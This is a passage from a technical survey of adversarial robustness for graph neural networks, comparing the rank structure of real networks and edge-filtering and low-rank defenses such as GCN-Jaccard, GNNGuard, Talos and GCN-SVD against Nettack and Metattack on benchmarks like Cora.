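The perfect matching is about as sparse as a graph without isolated nodes can be, and it has full rank. If the partners came from opposite classes, $h$ would drop to 0 and no other number in the row would change. The complete bipartite graph has the lowest rank in the table and no homophily. A 50-component approximation would reproduce the bipartite graph exactly but lose most of the matching. If features followed classes, a filter that deletes edges between unlike nodes would keep the matching and remove the bipartite graph's edges.

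The fourth graph illustrates why exact rank alone can mislead. It has full rank, but two components hold almost everything.

### What one changed edge does to the singular values

For example, a graph might consist of two separate groups of five nodes, each fully connected and with self-loops. Its adjacency matrix has two blocks of ones, and its nonzero singular values are 5 and 5. Two possible changes to this graph are adding one edge between the groups, as an attacker might, and deleting one edge inside a group.

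| Graph | Singular values | Exact rank | $s_2$ | Stable rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 5 | 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| One edge added between the groups | 5.24, 4.83, 0.83, 0.76 | 4 | 97.6% | 1.90 | 11.7 |
| One edge deleted inside a group | 5.00, 4.65, 1.00, 0.65 | 4 | 97.0% | 1.92 | 11.3 |

Removing the edge and adding the edge both double the exact rank and raise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The removal reduces the captured share slightly more than the addition does. The stable rank falls in both cases, so by that measure neither change makes the graph more complex. Rank and nuclear norm measure how far a graph departs from a pattern of complete blocks, whether or not an attacker caused the departure, so a missing link between two colleagues has much the same effect as a false link between strangers.

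Most pairs of nodes in a real community are not linked. About 4,075 of Cora's edges join papers of the same class, which is less than 1% of the same-class pairs. Replacing each entry of the adjacency matrix with the average linking rate between the two papers' classes gives a matrix of rank at most seven, which holds all the information the classes provide about links. If the classes were equal in size, this matrix would capture about 0.75% of the sum of the squared entries in the original. Almost all the rest reflects which particular papers cite each other.

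Graphs are usually argued to be low-rank because they contain communities. Jin and colleagues add that only a few factors influence who connects to whom in a social network. Both arguments concern the probabilities of links, which weakens them as evidence that an observed graph is low-rank. Thibeault and colleagues examine many random-graph models, including the standard community models, and find that the matrix of expected links is usually low-rank or a simple function of a low-rank matrix. But a single graph drawn from such a model generally has full rank, because its matrix is the expected matrix plus noise. If the noise is small, each singular value stays close to the corresponding one in the expected matrix. If the noise is large, it can hide the component produced by a community. In their simplest case, where the noise alone produces singular values from 0 to 2, a component of the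 expected matrix stands out only if its singular value is above 1.

### The dispute over real networks

Whether real networks have low rank was the subject of an open disagreement in 2020, and part of it was over what "rank" meant.

Seshadhri and colleagues studied how many dimensions it takes to generate a realistic network. In their model of a network with $n$ nodes, each node $i$ has a vector $v_i$, and nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked with probability $v_i\cdot v_j$, cut off at 0 and 1. The rank is the number of dimensions the vectors span. Real networks are sparse but have many triangles, even among nodes with few neighbours. They proved that if the model produces at least $\Delta n$ triangles among nodes of expected degree at most $c$, then for fixed $c$ and $\Delta$ the rank must grow at least as fast as $n/\log^2 n$, which is nearly proportional to $n$.

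The proof is easiest to follow when all vectors have the same length $L$:

1. No dot product can exceed $L^2$, so two neighbours of a node are linked to each other with probability at most $L^2$. The expected number of triangles is then at most $L^2c^2n$. To get $\Delta n$ of them, $L$ must be at least $\sqrt{\Delta}/c$.
2. Low degrees mean that most pairs of vectors have dot products near zero. The squared dot products over all pairs add up to at most about $cn(L^4+1)$.
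3. The rank lemma, applied to the matrix of dot products, has $n^2L^4$ in the numerator. The rank is therefore at least about $\frac{n}{c}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+c^4}$.

Triangles require long vectors, and low degrees require these vectors to point in different directions, but a low-dimensional space doesn't have enough directions. When the vectors have unequal lengths, the proof is harder and the bound is much weaker. The bound's constant is below one in 100 million in this case, so the theorem describes how rank grows but gives no useful minimum rank for a network of realistic size.

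Seshadhri and colleagues reduced four networks to 100 dimensions with a singular value decomposition and sampled 100 graphs from each result. The samples roughly matched the original networks' degrees and total number of triangles, but they had too few triangles among low-degree nodes, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This is consistent with the formula for the total number of triangles, one sixth of the sum of the adjacency matrix's cubed eigenvalues, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. On a Facebook network with about 4,000 nodes, even 2,000 dimensions didn't reproduce the triangles among low-degree nodes.

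A few months later, Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020) replied in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*. They gave each node two vectors, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and kept the cut-off at 0 and 1. Three dimensions are then enough to represent any number of separate, fully connected groups. The nodes can lie on a line, with members of a group at nearly the same point and different groups more than 2 apart. If each pair gets the value 2 minus the squared distance between its nodes, the matrix of these values has rank at most 3. Pairs in the same group get a value near 2, which the cut-off turns into 1, and pairs in different groups get a negative value, which it turns into 0. Chanpuriya and colleagues note that the adjacency matrix produced by the cut-off is itself "very far from low-rank".

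They also proved that $2c+1$ dimensions can reproduce any graph with maximum degree $c$ exactly. For real networks, they searched for exact factorisations in steps of 16 dimensions and compared the results with random graphs that had the same expected degrees. They reported the error of an ordinary truncated decomposition with the same number of components. Cutting values off at 0 and 1 can only reduce this error, so the error is an upper limit on $s_r$, shown in the last column.

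| Network | Dimensions for an exact fit ($r$) | Same, for random graphs with these degrees | Upper limit on $s_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 16 | 16 | 14% |
| Citeseer | 16 | 16 | 12% |
| Pubmed | 48 | 48 | 10% |
| Gnutella (file sharing) | 32 | 32 | 6% |
| Facebook | 32 | 96 | 56% |
| ca-HepPh (co-authors) | 32 | 96 | 60% |

The narrow theorem is compatible with the reply because it covers only models with one vector per node. But the reply refutes the broader conclusion of Seshadhri and colleagues that any embedding based on dot products needs nearly linear rank.

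The reply does not help a low-rank defense either. On the three citation networks, random graphs were just as easy to fit as the real ones, so the small number of dimensions reflects low degrees rather than communities. Chanpuriya and colleagues themselves warn that a sufficiently optimised embedding may overfit any graph of bounded degree. An attacked graph would pass the same test, since adding edges between nodes of modest degree does not change the maximum degree, and therefore does not change the $2c+1$ limit. A defense based on singular values also uses ordinary rank, and by that measure 16 components miss at least 86% of Cora.

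In a later, larger study, Thibeault and colleagues computed the singular values of 679 real networks, from connectomes to social networks, and found that they usually declined rapidly. The stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of nodes, while the exact rank was often close to the number of nodes. The other two papers don't contradict this, but it supports a low-rank defense less than it seems to. In an unweighted graph with $n$ nodes, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is at least the average degree $\bar d$, so the stable rank can't exceed $n/\bar d$. Any such graph with an average degree of 10 or more therefore has a stable rank of at most 10% of the number of nodes, even if its edges are random.

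Hubs can also keep the stable rank low in sparser graphs. The version of Pubmed that Chanpuriya and colleagues used has 19,581 nodes, and a single node with 171 neighbours limits the stable rank to at most 513, or 2.6% of the number of nodes. Yet 48 components capture no more than about 10% of the sum of squared singular values. Thibeault and colleagues caution that effective ranks are often a non-negligible fraction of the number of nodes. On Cora, an effective rank equal to 10% of the number of nodes would mean about 250 components.

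Different measures of low rank can give very different results for the same graph, as the Facebook network shows. Its stable rank is at most 92. The top 32 components capture up to 56% of the sum of squared singular values, and two 32-dimensional vectors per node, with a cut-off, reproduce every edge. But 2,000 ordinary components don't recover the triangles among its low-degree nodes.

### Checking a particular graph

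For a defense that keeps or favours the strongest components, the captured share is the most direct of these measures. To interpret it:

1. Use the matrix that the defense actually decomposes. In plain $A$ the hubs dominate the leading components, and normalising by degree reduces their influence.
2. Compute $s_r$ for the number of components the defense keeps. If it has no fixed number, find how many components are needed to capture 90%.
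3. Rewire the graph at random several times while keeping every node's degree, and compute $s_r$ for each copy. If the real graph scores no higher, its leading components reflect degrees rather than communities.
4. Compute the share separately for each node. In the notation of the singular value decomposition, the top $r$ components capture $\sum_{k\le r}\sigma_k^2u_{ik}^2/d_i$ of node $i$'s row of $A$, where $u_{ik}$ is the node's entry in the $k$-th left singular vector and $d_i$ is its degree.

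The per-node figures matter because the overall share gives hubs more weight, as edge homophily does. A graph can have a fairly high $s_r$ while most of its low-degree nodes lose nearly all their links in the approximation. This could affect most of Cora, where 95% of papers have nine neighbours or fewer. A low share doesn't prove that accuracy will suffer, because the lost detail may have little to do with the classes. Measuring any loss of accuracy requires training a classifier on the approximated clean graph and comparing it with one trained on the original.

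## Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

The most direct way to use feature smoothness is to score each edge by how similar its two nodes are and remove the edges with low scores. GCN-Jaccard does this once, before training, while GNNGuard repeats the comparison at every layer of the network. Talos also compares the nodes' surroundings, and like the other two methods, it needs node features.

### GCN-Jaccard

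Wu and colleagues based their filter on an experiment with learned edge weights. After they attacked one node of Cora-ML with Nettack, the retrained GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the model learn a weight for every edge during training, it classified the same node correctly with a confidence of 0.912 and gave low weights to most of the edges between nodes with little in common. This suggested that deleting such edges before training could have a similar effect without the extra parameters.

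The filter scores each edge by Jaccard similarity. If nodes $u$ and $v$ share $M_{11}$ binary features, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ features belong only to $u$ or only to $v$, the score is

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

Features that neither node has don't count. Without that rule any two papers would look alike, since each lacks nearly all of the 1,433 words. The defense then has three steps:

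1. Compute $J_{uv}$ for every edge.
2. Delete the edges whose score is at or below a threshold. Wu and colleagues used 0, which deletes only edges between nodes that share no features.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

In the earlier example of node 200 in Cora-ML, the filter would remove the two edges that Nettack added, which score 0. It would have kept the original edge to node 1582, which scores 0.113, but Nettack deleted that edge and the filter can't restore it. Node 200 therefore has three neighbours before the attack, four after it, and at most two after the defense.

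On 40 nodes attacked with Nettack, the filter raised accuracy from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and to 77.5% on Citeseer. It needs only one pass over the edges, and even an unoptimised version added only a few seconds to training.

### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard judges an edge by the raw features alone. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the comparison inside the network, where layer $k$ has its own vector $h_u^k$ for each node. From the second layer on, these vectors also contain information from the node's neighbours. Each layer goes through four steps:

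1. **Similarity.** Compute the cosine similarity $s_{uv}^k$ of $h_u^k$ and $h_v^k$ for every edge.
2. **Renormalised weights.** Let $\hat N_u^k$ be the number of $u$'s neighbours with a nonzero similarity to it. The node itself gets the weight $1/(\hat N_u^k+1)$, and its neighbours divide the rest in proportion to their similarity:
$$\alpha_{uv}^k = \frac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}^k}\cdot\frac{\hat N_u^k}{\hat N_u^k+1}.$$
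3. **Pruning.** An edge has two weights, $\alpha_{uv}^k$ and $\alpha_{vu}^k$, because its two nodes have different neighbourhoods. A small learned function turns the pair into a score, and the layer drops the edge if the score is below a threshold chosen by the user.
4. **Memory.** Blend the result $\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$ with the weight from the layer before, $\omega_{uv}^k = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$, where the model learns $\beta$. This keeps a layer that prunes many edges at once from destabilising training.

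The layer then multiplies each neighbour's contribution by $\omega_{uv}^k$ before adding them up.

The published code works differently. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, who followed it closely, it disables the learned pruning and instead drops every edge with a cosine similarity below 0.1. It then rescales the surviving similarities of each node to sum to 1, adds the node itself with weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of surviving neighbours, and applies the exponential function to all of these weights. Take a node whose three neighbours have similarities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05:

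| | Similarity | Share by the paper's formula, before pruning | Share in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour a | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Neighbour b | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Neighbour c | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |
| The node itself | | 0.25 | 0.29 |

These shares are calculated before the memory step and the GCN's usual degree normalisation. Neighbour a is twice as similar as neighbour b but gets only 1.4 times the weight in the code, because the exponential turns values between 0 and 1 into values between 1 and 2.72. No surviving neighbour can therefore get more than 2.72 times the weight of another, and for a node with dozens of neighbours the weights are almost equal. The version of GNNGuard that most people run is therefore close to a hard cosine filter, recomputed at each layer.

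Zhang and Zitnik tested the parts of their defense separately on ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, using Nettack to change edges at each target node. Accuracy on the target nodes was 23.5% for an undefended GCN, 35.0% with reweighting and memory but no pruning, 40.5% with pruning but no memory, and 42.5% with the full method. Pruning contributed more than memory for all five GNNs they tried.

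### Comparing structural roles instead of features

For graphs in which neighbouring nodes have dissimilar features, Zhang and Zitnik proposed replacing the vectors in the first step with graphlet degree vectors. A graphlet is a small subgraph, such as a triangle or a star, and the vector counts how often a node occupies each position in each kind of graphlet. Two nodes with similar counts have similar roles in the network, even if their features differ.

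The modified GNNGuard was tested on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, made of cycles with small house shapes attached. The nodes had no features, and their labels were their structural roles. Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and the modified GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%.

This is weak evidence for real heterophilous graphs, because the labels were defined by the same property that the similarity measures. The method also still assumes that neighbours are alike, though in role rather than in features. In a trading network, a large seller and its occasional buyers differ in both. An attacker who changes edges can also change the graphlet counts that the defense relies on, but not the node features.

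The GNNGuard code that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe compares only the network's own node vectors and has no graphlet step. Anyone relying on GNNGuard to handle heterophily has reason to check which version they have, especially since Zhu and colleagues found that it protected almost none of the targeted nodes on FB100.

### Results on homophilous graphs

Several groups have tested these filters on Cora under Metattack at a 25% budget, and their results disagree. Two of the groups, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Talos* and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, were also presenting their own defenses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

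| | GCN, clean | GCN-Jaccard, clean | GNNGuard, clean | GCN, attacked | GCN-Jaccard, attacked | GNNGuard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 83.5 | 82.1 | – | 47.5 | 60.8 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 83.1 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 83.4 | 84.6 | – | 45.7 | 72.3 | – |
| Zhang and Zitnik | 82.6 | – | – | 53.1 | – | 72.9 |

Every group found that the filters help a lot at this budget, but it is less clear whether they beat a classifier that ignores the graph. Jin and colleagues' features-only model scored 62.1%, which is above two of the three GCN-Jaccard results and well below the third. Fang and colleagues used the same split sizes as Jin and colleagues, so split size doesn't explain the 11-point gap, but the attack might. Jin and colleagues used the version of Metattack that relies on predicted labels, while the formula Fang and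 colleagues give uses only the training labels. A similarity filter may well catch the edges chosen by one version more easily than those chosen by the other.

The benefit also varies with the attack budget and the graph. At a 5% budget on Cora, Jin and colleagues measured 79.1% accuracy for GCN-Jaccard and 76.6% for the undefended GCN. At 20% on Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard scored 59.3%, below the undefended GCN's 62.0%. On Pubmed, GCN-Jaccard still scored 83.7% with a quarter of the edges changed, but the features-only model scored about 84%.

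Under targeted attacks on Cora, Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 25.0% to 70.5%, compared with 52.5% for GCN-Jaccard. They describe this as close to the 82.6% accuracy without an attack, but they chose 40 target nodes that had been classified correctly before the attack, so the fairer reference point is 100%. On ogbn-arxiv and a network of disease-related proteins, GNNGuard reached only about 43%.

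*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* is a stricter test in some respects. It tunes every model on clean data, repeats the experiment over five splits, and includes nodes with many and with few neighbours among its 50 targets. Averaged over its seven attacks with a budget of one edge, these are the shares of targets misclassified:

| | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
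|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7% | 7.4% | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Citeseer | 25.4% | 3.9% | 29.9% | 4.5% |

GNNGuard clearly works against these attacks, but the figures exclude its errors on the clean graph, because the benchmark picks only targets that the tested model already classifies correctly. The attacks in this comparison were also not adapted to the defense.

### Choosing a threshold

Removing edges below a similarity threshold deletes original edges as well as adversarial ones. Li and colleagues count 548 linked pairs on Cora with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01. If that count refers to the clean graph, a filter with a threshold of 0.01, the mildest useful one, deletes about 11% of the original edges. An attacker with a 5% budget adds at most about 250 edges, so the filter would delete at least two original edges for each adversarial one.

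Accuracy falls less than you would expect from this ratio. In the table above, filtering the clean graph changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +1.2 points. Wu and colleagues expected something like this, because averaging a paper's features with those of a very different paper often blurs them. About a fifth of Cora's edges join papers of different classes, and pairs with no words in common are probably more common among these than among edges within a class.

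The choice of cut-off can't make up for features that separate original and adversarial edges poorly. After a 25% attack on Cora with PGD, a gradient-based global attack, Li and colleagues found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.46 between the Jaccard scores of original and adversarial edges. This distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so at any cut-off, the share of adversarial edges removed exceeds the share of original edges removed by at most 46 percentage points. A filter that removes 11% of the original edges would therefore remove at most 57% of the adversarial ones. On Photo and Computers, two networks of Amazon products, the distances were 0.39 and 0.38.

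Thresholds of 0 and 0.01 usually give the same result, because two papers that share one word score 0.01 or less only if they contain at least 100 distinct words between them. Jin and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1. A threshold of 0.12 would delete the original edge between nodes 200 and 1582.

GNNGuard's cut-off is stricter than it looks next to these numbers. For two papers with equally many words, a cosine similarity of 0.1 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. Two 20-word papers with one word in common have a cosine similarity of 0.05, so GNNGuard's first layer drops their edge, while a Jaccard filter at 0 keeps it. This may partly explain why GNNGuard loses more accuracy than the Jaccard filter on clean graphs. Zhang and Zitnik report clean accuracy comparable to the undefended model's, but Li and colleagues measured a loss of 6.5 points on Cora. *A Simple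 and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports 77.5% for GNNGuard and 80.9% for GCN-Jaccard on clean Cora. In the same comparison, GNNGuard reaches 82.5% when it protects a GIN, another type of GNN, so the loss depends on which model it protects.

Defenders usually try several thresholds and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. This makes sense against poisoning, because the validation nodes are in the attacked graph too. But an evasion attack comes after tuning, and tuning on clean validation nodes favours the threshold that least reduces clean accuracy, often the lowest. A defender who expects evasion has to attack the validation nodes first and tune on the result.

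### Graphs without usable features

Polblogs has no node features, so researchers usually give a GCN an identity matrix instead, in which each node has one feature that no other node shares. Any two nodes then have a similarity of 0, and GCN-Jaccard would delete every edge. Jin and colleagues therefore left GCN-Jaccard out of their Polblogs results.

The Jaccard score works poorly as a filter for dense numerical features. The implementation that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe first converts features to zeros and ones, so if nearly every entry is nonzero, almost all nodes look identical and the filter removes no edges. Cosine similarity avoids this problem, but its threshold has to be set separately for each dataset.

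### Nodes with few neighbours

Losing 11% of the edges affects some nodes much more than others. If each edge had an independent 11% chance of deletion, a node with one neighbour would be isolated 11% of the time, and a node with four neighbours almost never. Real deletions are probably concentrated on fewer nodes, because a paper with a short or unusual word list is likely to have little in common with any of its neighbours. A GCN classifies an isolated node from its own features alone, so the node loses the information from useful edges as well as the influence of the attacker's.

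Fang and colleagues examined how defenses treat nodes with few neighbours. On Cora, after the 25% attack, GCN-Jaccard scored 72.3% on all test nodes and 71.4% on those with at most five neighbours. Most nodes in Cora have at most five neighbours, so the two groups largely overlap, and the 0.9-point difference understates the gap between low-degree nodes and the rest. If low-degree nodes made up 80% of the test set, the remaining 20% would score about 76%, or about 4.5 points more. On the clean graph, the same calculation gives a gap of about 1.5 points.

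In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the undefended GCN's accuracy on low-degree nodes was 1.7 points below its overall accuracy after the attack, and GCN-Jaccard's was 1.0 point below. GCN-Jaccard's filter therefore narrowed the gap that the attack had opened, but didn't close it. These results support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that defenses have a similar or even worse bias against low-degree nodes than ordinary GNNs. Low-degree nodes are also easier to attack in the first place, so deleting edges may not have caused the remaining gap.

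Fang and colleagues' defense, De2GNN, adds edges as well as removing them. After a Jaccard filter, it trains a GNN on the filtered graph and uses its predictions to link each confidently classified low-degree node to a few nodes that very probably belong to the same class. It also builds a second graph that joins each node to those with the most similar features, and learns how much weight to give each graph for every node. De2GNN scored 74.9% on Cora's low-degree nodes, compared with 71.8% without the added same-class edges and 62.7% without the initial filter. The filter therefore contributed about 12 points and the added edges about 3. However, adding edges makes the defense rely more on homophily, because a wrong prediction now creates misleading edges. Adding more neighbours per node slightly lowered accuracy, which they attribute to such errors.

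### Talos: comparing neighbourhoods

Two papers on the same subject can have no words in common even when the papers they cite, and those that cite them, share many. Talos accounts for this. Li and colleagues first tried extending the Jaccard filter to nodes connected through intermediaries, but on Cora the number of dissimilar pairs rose from 548 among direct neighbours to 44,799 at three steps. Cutting all of these connections would destroy much of the graph.

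They instead defined a single score for the whole graph. Let $\mathcal J$ be the matrix of Jaccard similarities between all pairs of nodes. The entry $(A^k)_{ij}$ counts the paths of $k$ steps from $i$ to $j$, including those that revisit nodes. Global homophily adds up the similarity at the two ends of every path and discounts longer paths by a factor $\alpha$ per step:

$$\mathrm{Hom} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\alpha^k \sum_{i,j}(A^k)_{ij}\,\mathcal J_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\mathcal J_{ij}, \qquad M=(I-\alpha A)^{-1}.$$

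The sum is finite only if $\alpha$ is smaller than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$. On Pubmed, where one node has 171 neighbours, $\alpha$ must therefore be below 0.077.

Removing the edge between $u$ and $v$ changes the total by approximately $-2\alpha\,(M\mathcal J M)_{uv}$. These matrices have no negative entries, so deleting an edge can never raise the total, although Li and colleagues describe the method as enhancing homophily. Talos computes $M\mathcal J M$ once, deletes the $n$ edges that contribute least to the total (those with the smallest entries), and passes the resulting graph to any GNN.

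Keeping only the terms up to one factor of $\alpha$ shows what the score measures:

$$(M\mathcal J M)_{uv} \approx J_{uv} + \alpha\left(\sum_{i\in N(u)} J_{iv} + \sum_{j\in N(v)} J_{uj}\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and an original edge joins two papers with no shared words. Each paper has three other neighbours, all with a similarity of 0.1 to the other paper. The two papers are also neighbours of each other, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself, so each of the two sums is 1.3 and the edge scores $0.05\times 2.6=0.13$. An adversarial edge joins two papers with a similarity of 0.02, and neither paper's other neighbours share any words with the other paper. This edge scores $0.02+0.05\times 2=0.12$. A Jaccard filter with a threshold of 0 deletes the original edge and keeps the adversarial one, while Talos would delete the adversarial edge first.

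The wider comparison separates original from adversarial edges better. In the PGD test, the distance between their score distributions rose from 0.46 to 0.66 on Cora, from 0.39 to 0.51 on Photo and from 0.38 to 0.57 on Computers. Under Metattack at 25%, Talos reached 87.0% on Photo, against 79.7% for GCN-Jaccard and 66.2% for GNNGuard. On Cora it scored 65.3%, slightly behind GNNGuard's 65.8%. Training on Photo took about 3 seconds with Talos and more than 20 minutes with GNNGuard.

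Li and colleagues offer another, less convincing argument for looking beyond direct neighbours. An attacker can mislead node A by joining its neighbour B to a dissimilar node C, and they suggest that a filter confined to A's own edges would miss this. But GCN-Jaccard checks every edge in the graph, including the one between B and C.

Talos requires the user to set how many edges to delete, and this number affects accuracy on a clean graph. In three of Li and colleagues' experiments with a GCN on unattacked Cora, Talos reached 82.7%, 81.1% and 79.7%, while the undefended model stayed at about 83%. The edge scores may also disadvantage nodes with few neighbours. The sums in the approximation grow with the number of neighbours, so an edge between two sparsely connected papers tends to rank low even if it is genuine. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy by degree, which would settle this.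 Memory also limits Talos, because $M\mathcal J M$ has an entry for every pair of nodes. Storing it for a graph with a million nodes would take about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Talos still assumes that linked nodes have similar features, either directly or through the nodes around them. In a network where edges normally join dissimilar nodes with dissimilar surroundings, it would rank many of the original edges among the lowest.

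## Replacing the graph with a low-rank approximation

A low-rank defense keeps the strongest components of the adjacency matrix and discards the rest, on the assumption that the attacker's edges lie mostly in the discarded part. GCN-SVD trains directly on the components it keeps, while GARNET uses them to build a new, sparse graph. Unlike the similarity filters, a low-rank defense doesn't need node features, so it also works on a network without them, such as Polblogs.

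### GCN-SVD

The method comes from Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, and has three steps:

1. Compute the $r$ largest singular values $\sigma_i$ of the adjacency matrix, with their singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$.
2. Replace the matrix with $A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$.
3. Train a GCN on $A_r$.

They truncate the feature matrix in the same way, because Nettack can change features as well as edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues doubt that this protects the features. In their preliminary tests against feature changes, GCN-SVD was not considerably more robust than an undefended GCN.

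$A_r$ is the rank-$r$ matrix closest to $A$ in squared error. Its error is the sum of the discarded squared singular values, $\sigma_{r+1}^2+\sigma_{r+2}^2+\dots$. Any other rank-$r$ matrix $B$ has at least this error, because the $i$-th singular value of $A-B$ is at least $\sigma_{i+r}$. This only guarantees that $A_r$ is close to the matrix the defender has, which may already be poisoned. The squared error also weights every pair of nodes equally, regardless of how much the pair matters for classification.

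Nearly every entry of the low-rank approximation $A_r$ is nonzero, so almost every pair of nodes is connected. Some entries are negative, which makes the GCN subtract a node's features instead of adding them. On Cora, $A_r$ replaces roughly 10,000 entries equal to 1 with about 6.2 million weights.

In the earlier example of two groups of five joined by a false edge, keeping two components lowers the weight of that edge from 1 to 0.37. But it also creates weights of 0.16 between each end of the edge and the other four members of the opposite group, and weights of −0.04 between the remaining cross-group pairs. Each end therefore still receives a total weight of 1.00 from the opposite group. If the members of a group have similar features, the GCN computes almost the same misleading average as it did without truncation. Truncation can only remove a false edge properly if the kept components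 hardly involve the nodes the edge joins.

### The evidence from Nettack

Entezari and colleagues expected an attack on one node to change the graph only slightly, and therefore to affect the components with small singular values. They plotted the singular values before and after Nettack attacked a single node, and did the same for further attacks. The attacks changed the small singular values but left the large ones nearly the same.

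Many harmless changes would produce the same plot. No singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the change, which is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ for five changed edges at one node. The plot also has a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.01 to 0.02 looks as large as one from 10 to 20. The plot shows that Nettack's changes are small, but it doesn't show that weak components are a sign of an attack.

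The accuracy results are better evidence. For each of five data splits, Entezari and colleagues attacked 40 test nodes. Ten were the GCN's most confident correct predictions, ten its least confident correct ones, and the other 20 were random. A target with $d$ neighbours received $d+2$ changes. With $r=10$, these are the percentages of targets classified correctly:

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
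|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| GCN, attacked | 2 | 1 | 6 or 9 |
| GCN-SVD, clean | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| GCN-SVD, attacked | 64 | 59 | 62 |

(The paper gives two values for the attacked GCN on Polblogs.) The defense works against this attack, but the attacked GCN-SVD remains 19 to 28 points below the clean GCN. That is not quite "close to the performance on the clean graph", as the paper claims it is. Truncation also lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 points when there is no attack.

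### Choosing the number of components

Entezari and colleagues derived a rule for $r$ from the shape of a targeted attack. All $d+2$ changed edges touch the target, so they form a star, and a star with $n$ edges has a largest singular value of $\sqrt n$. If $\sigma_r > \sqrt{d+2}$, they argue, the attack is weaker than every kept component and truncation discards it. At $r=10$, they estimate that 0.13% of nodes on Citeseer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on Polblogs have a degree of $\sigma_{10}^2$ or more. On all three graphs, 10 components gave better results than 5, 15 or 50.

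The rule only sets an upper limit on $r$ and doesn't account for what truncation does to the original graph. For example, a community of five people who all know each other forms a component of strength 4, while Nettack's changes to a node with 20 neighbours have a strength of $\sqrt{22}\approx4.7$. If the two were separate components, any $r$ large enough to keep the community would also keep the attack.

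They usually aren't separate, which creates a second problem, because truncation can remove the real neighbours of a node in a small community and keep the influence of a false one. Suppose a graph consists of a fully connected group of ten and a triangle, and an attacker joins one node of the triangle, the target, to one node of the large group. With $r=1$, the approximation describes almost only the large group. The target's total weight from its two real neighbours falls from 2 to 0.003, while its weight from the large group is 1.04, now spread over all ten members. Counting the self-loop that the GCN adds after truncation, the target had three units of correct weight and one misleading unit before the defense, and has about one of each after it. (The GCN's degree normalisation changes these proportions but not their direction.)

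In real graphs, the strongest components often describe hubs instead of communities. A hub's strength is at least the square root of its degree, while a community has a strength of about $d$ if its members each have about $d$ links inside it, regardless of its size. On Cora, where the average paper has 4.1 links, a hub with 17 neighbours is about as strong as a typical community. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors are usually concentrated on a few nodes. Truncation preserves edges to those nodes, which their adaptive attack exploits.

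Published tests may not show how much low-rank approximation harms sparsely connected nodes. When Jin and colleagues tested defenses against Nettack, they attacked only nodes with more than ten neighbours, which excludes at least 95% of the nodes in Cora. *GARNET* uses the same selection rule on Cora and Pubmed.

Two measurements on clean Cora suggest how much $r$ matters. Jin and colleagues tuned $r$ between 5 and 200, and GCN-SVD scored 80.6% against the GCN's 83.5%, a loss of 2.9 points. *GARNET* fixes $r$ at 50 and reports a loss of 7.5 points. Under Metattack at a 20% budget, GCN-SVD with 50 components beat the undefended GCN by 6.2 points, while the tuned version was 0.6 points worse than the GCN. This trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is expected if the tuning favoured more than 50 components, although differences between the experiments could also contribute. *GARNET*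 also shows clean accuracy rising as $r$ increases from 50 towards 2,000.

### Why the protection did not carry over to Metattack

Jin and colleagues tested GCN-SVD against Metattack, with these accuracies in percent:

| | GCN, clean | GCN-SVD, clean | GCN, 5% budget | GCN-SVD, 5% budget | GCN, 25% budget | GCN-SVD, 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5 | 80.6 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 47.5 | 52.1 |
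| Citeseer | 72.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| Polblogs | 95.7 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 89.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 75.5 | 82.7 |

They explain the rapid drop by saying that GCN-SVD was designed for targeted attacks and can't adapt well to global ones, but the size of the attack evidently matters as well as its type. On Polblogs at a 5% budget, GCN-SVD beat the undefended model by 16 points against the same global attack that defeated it at 25%.

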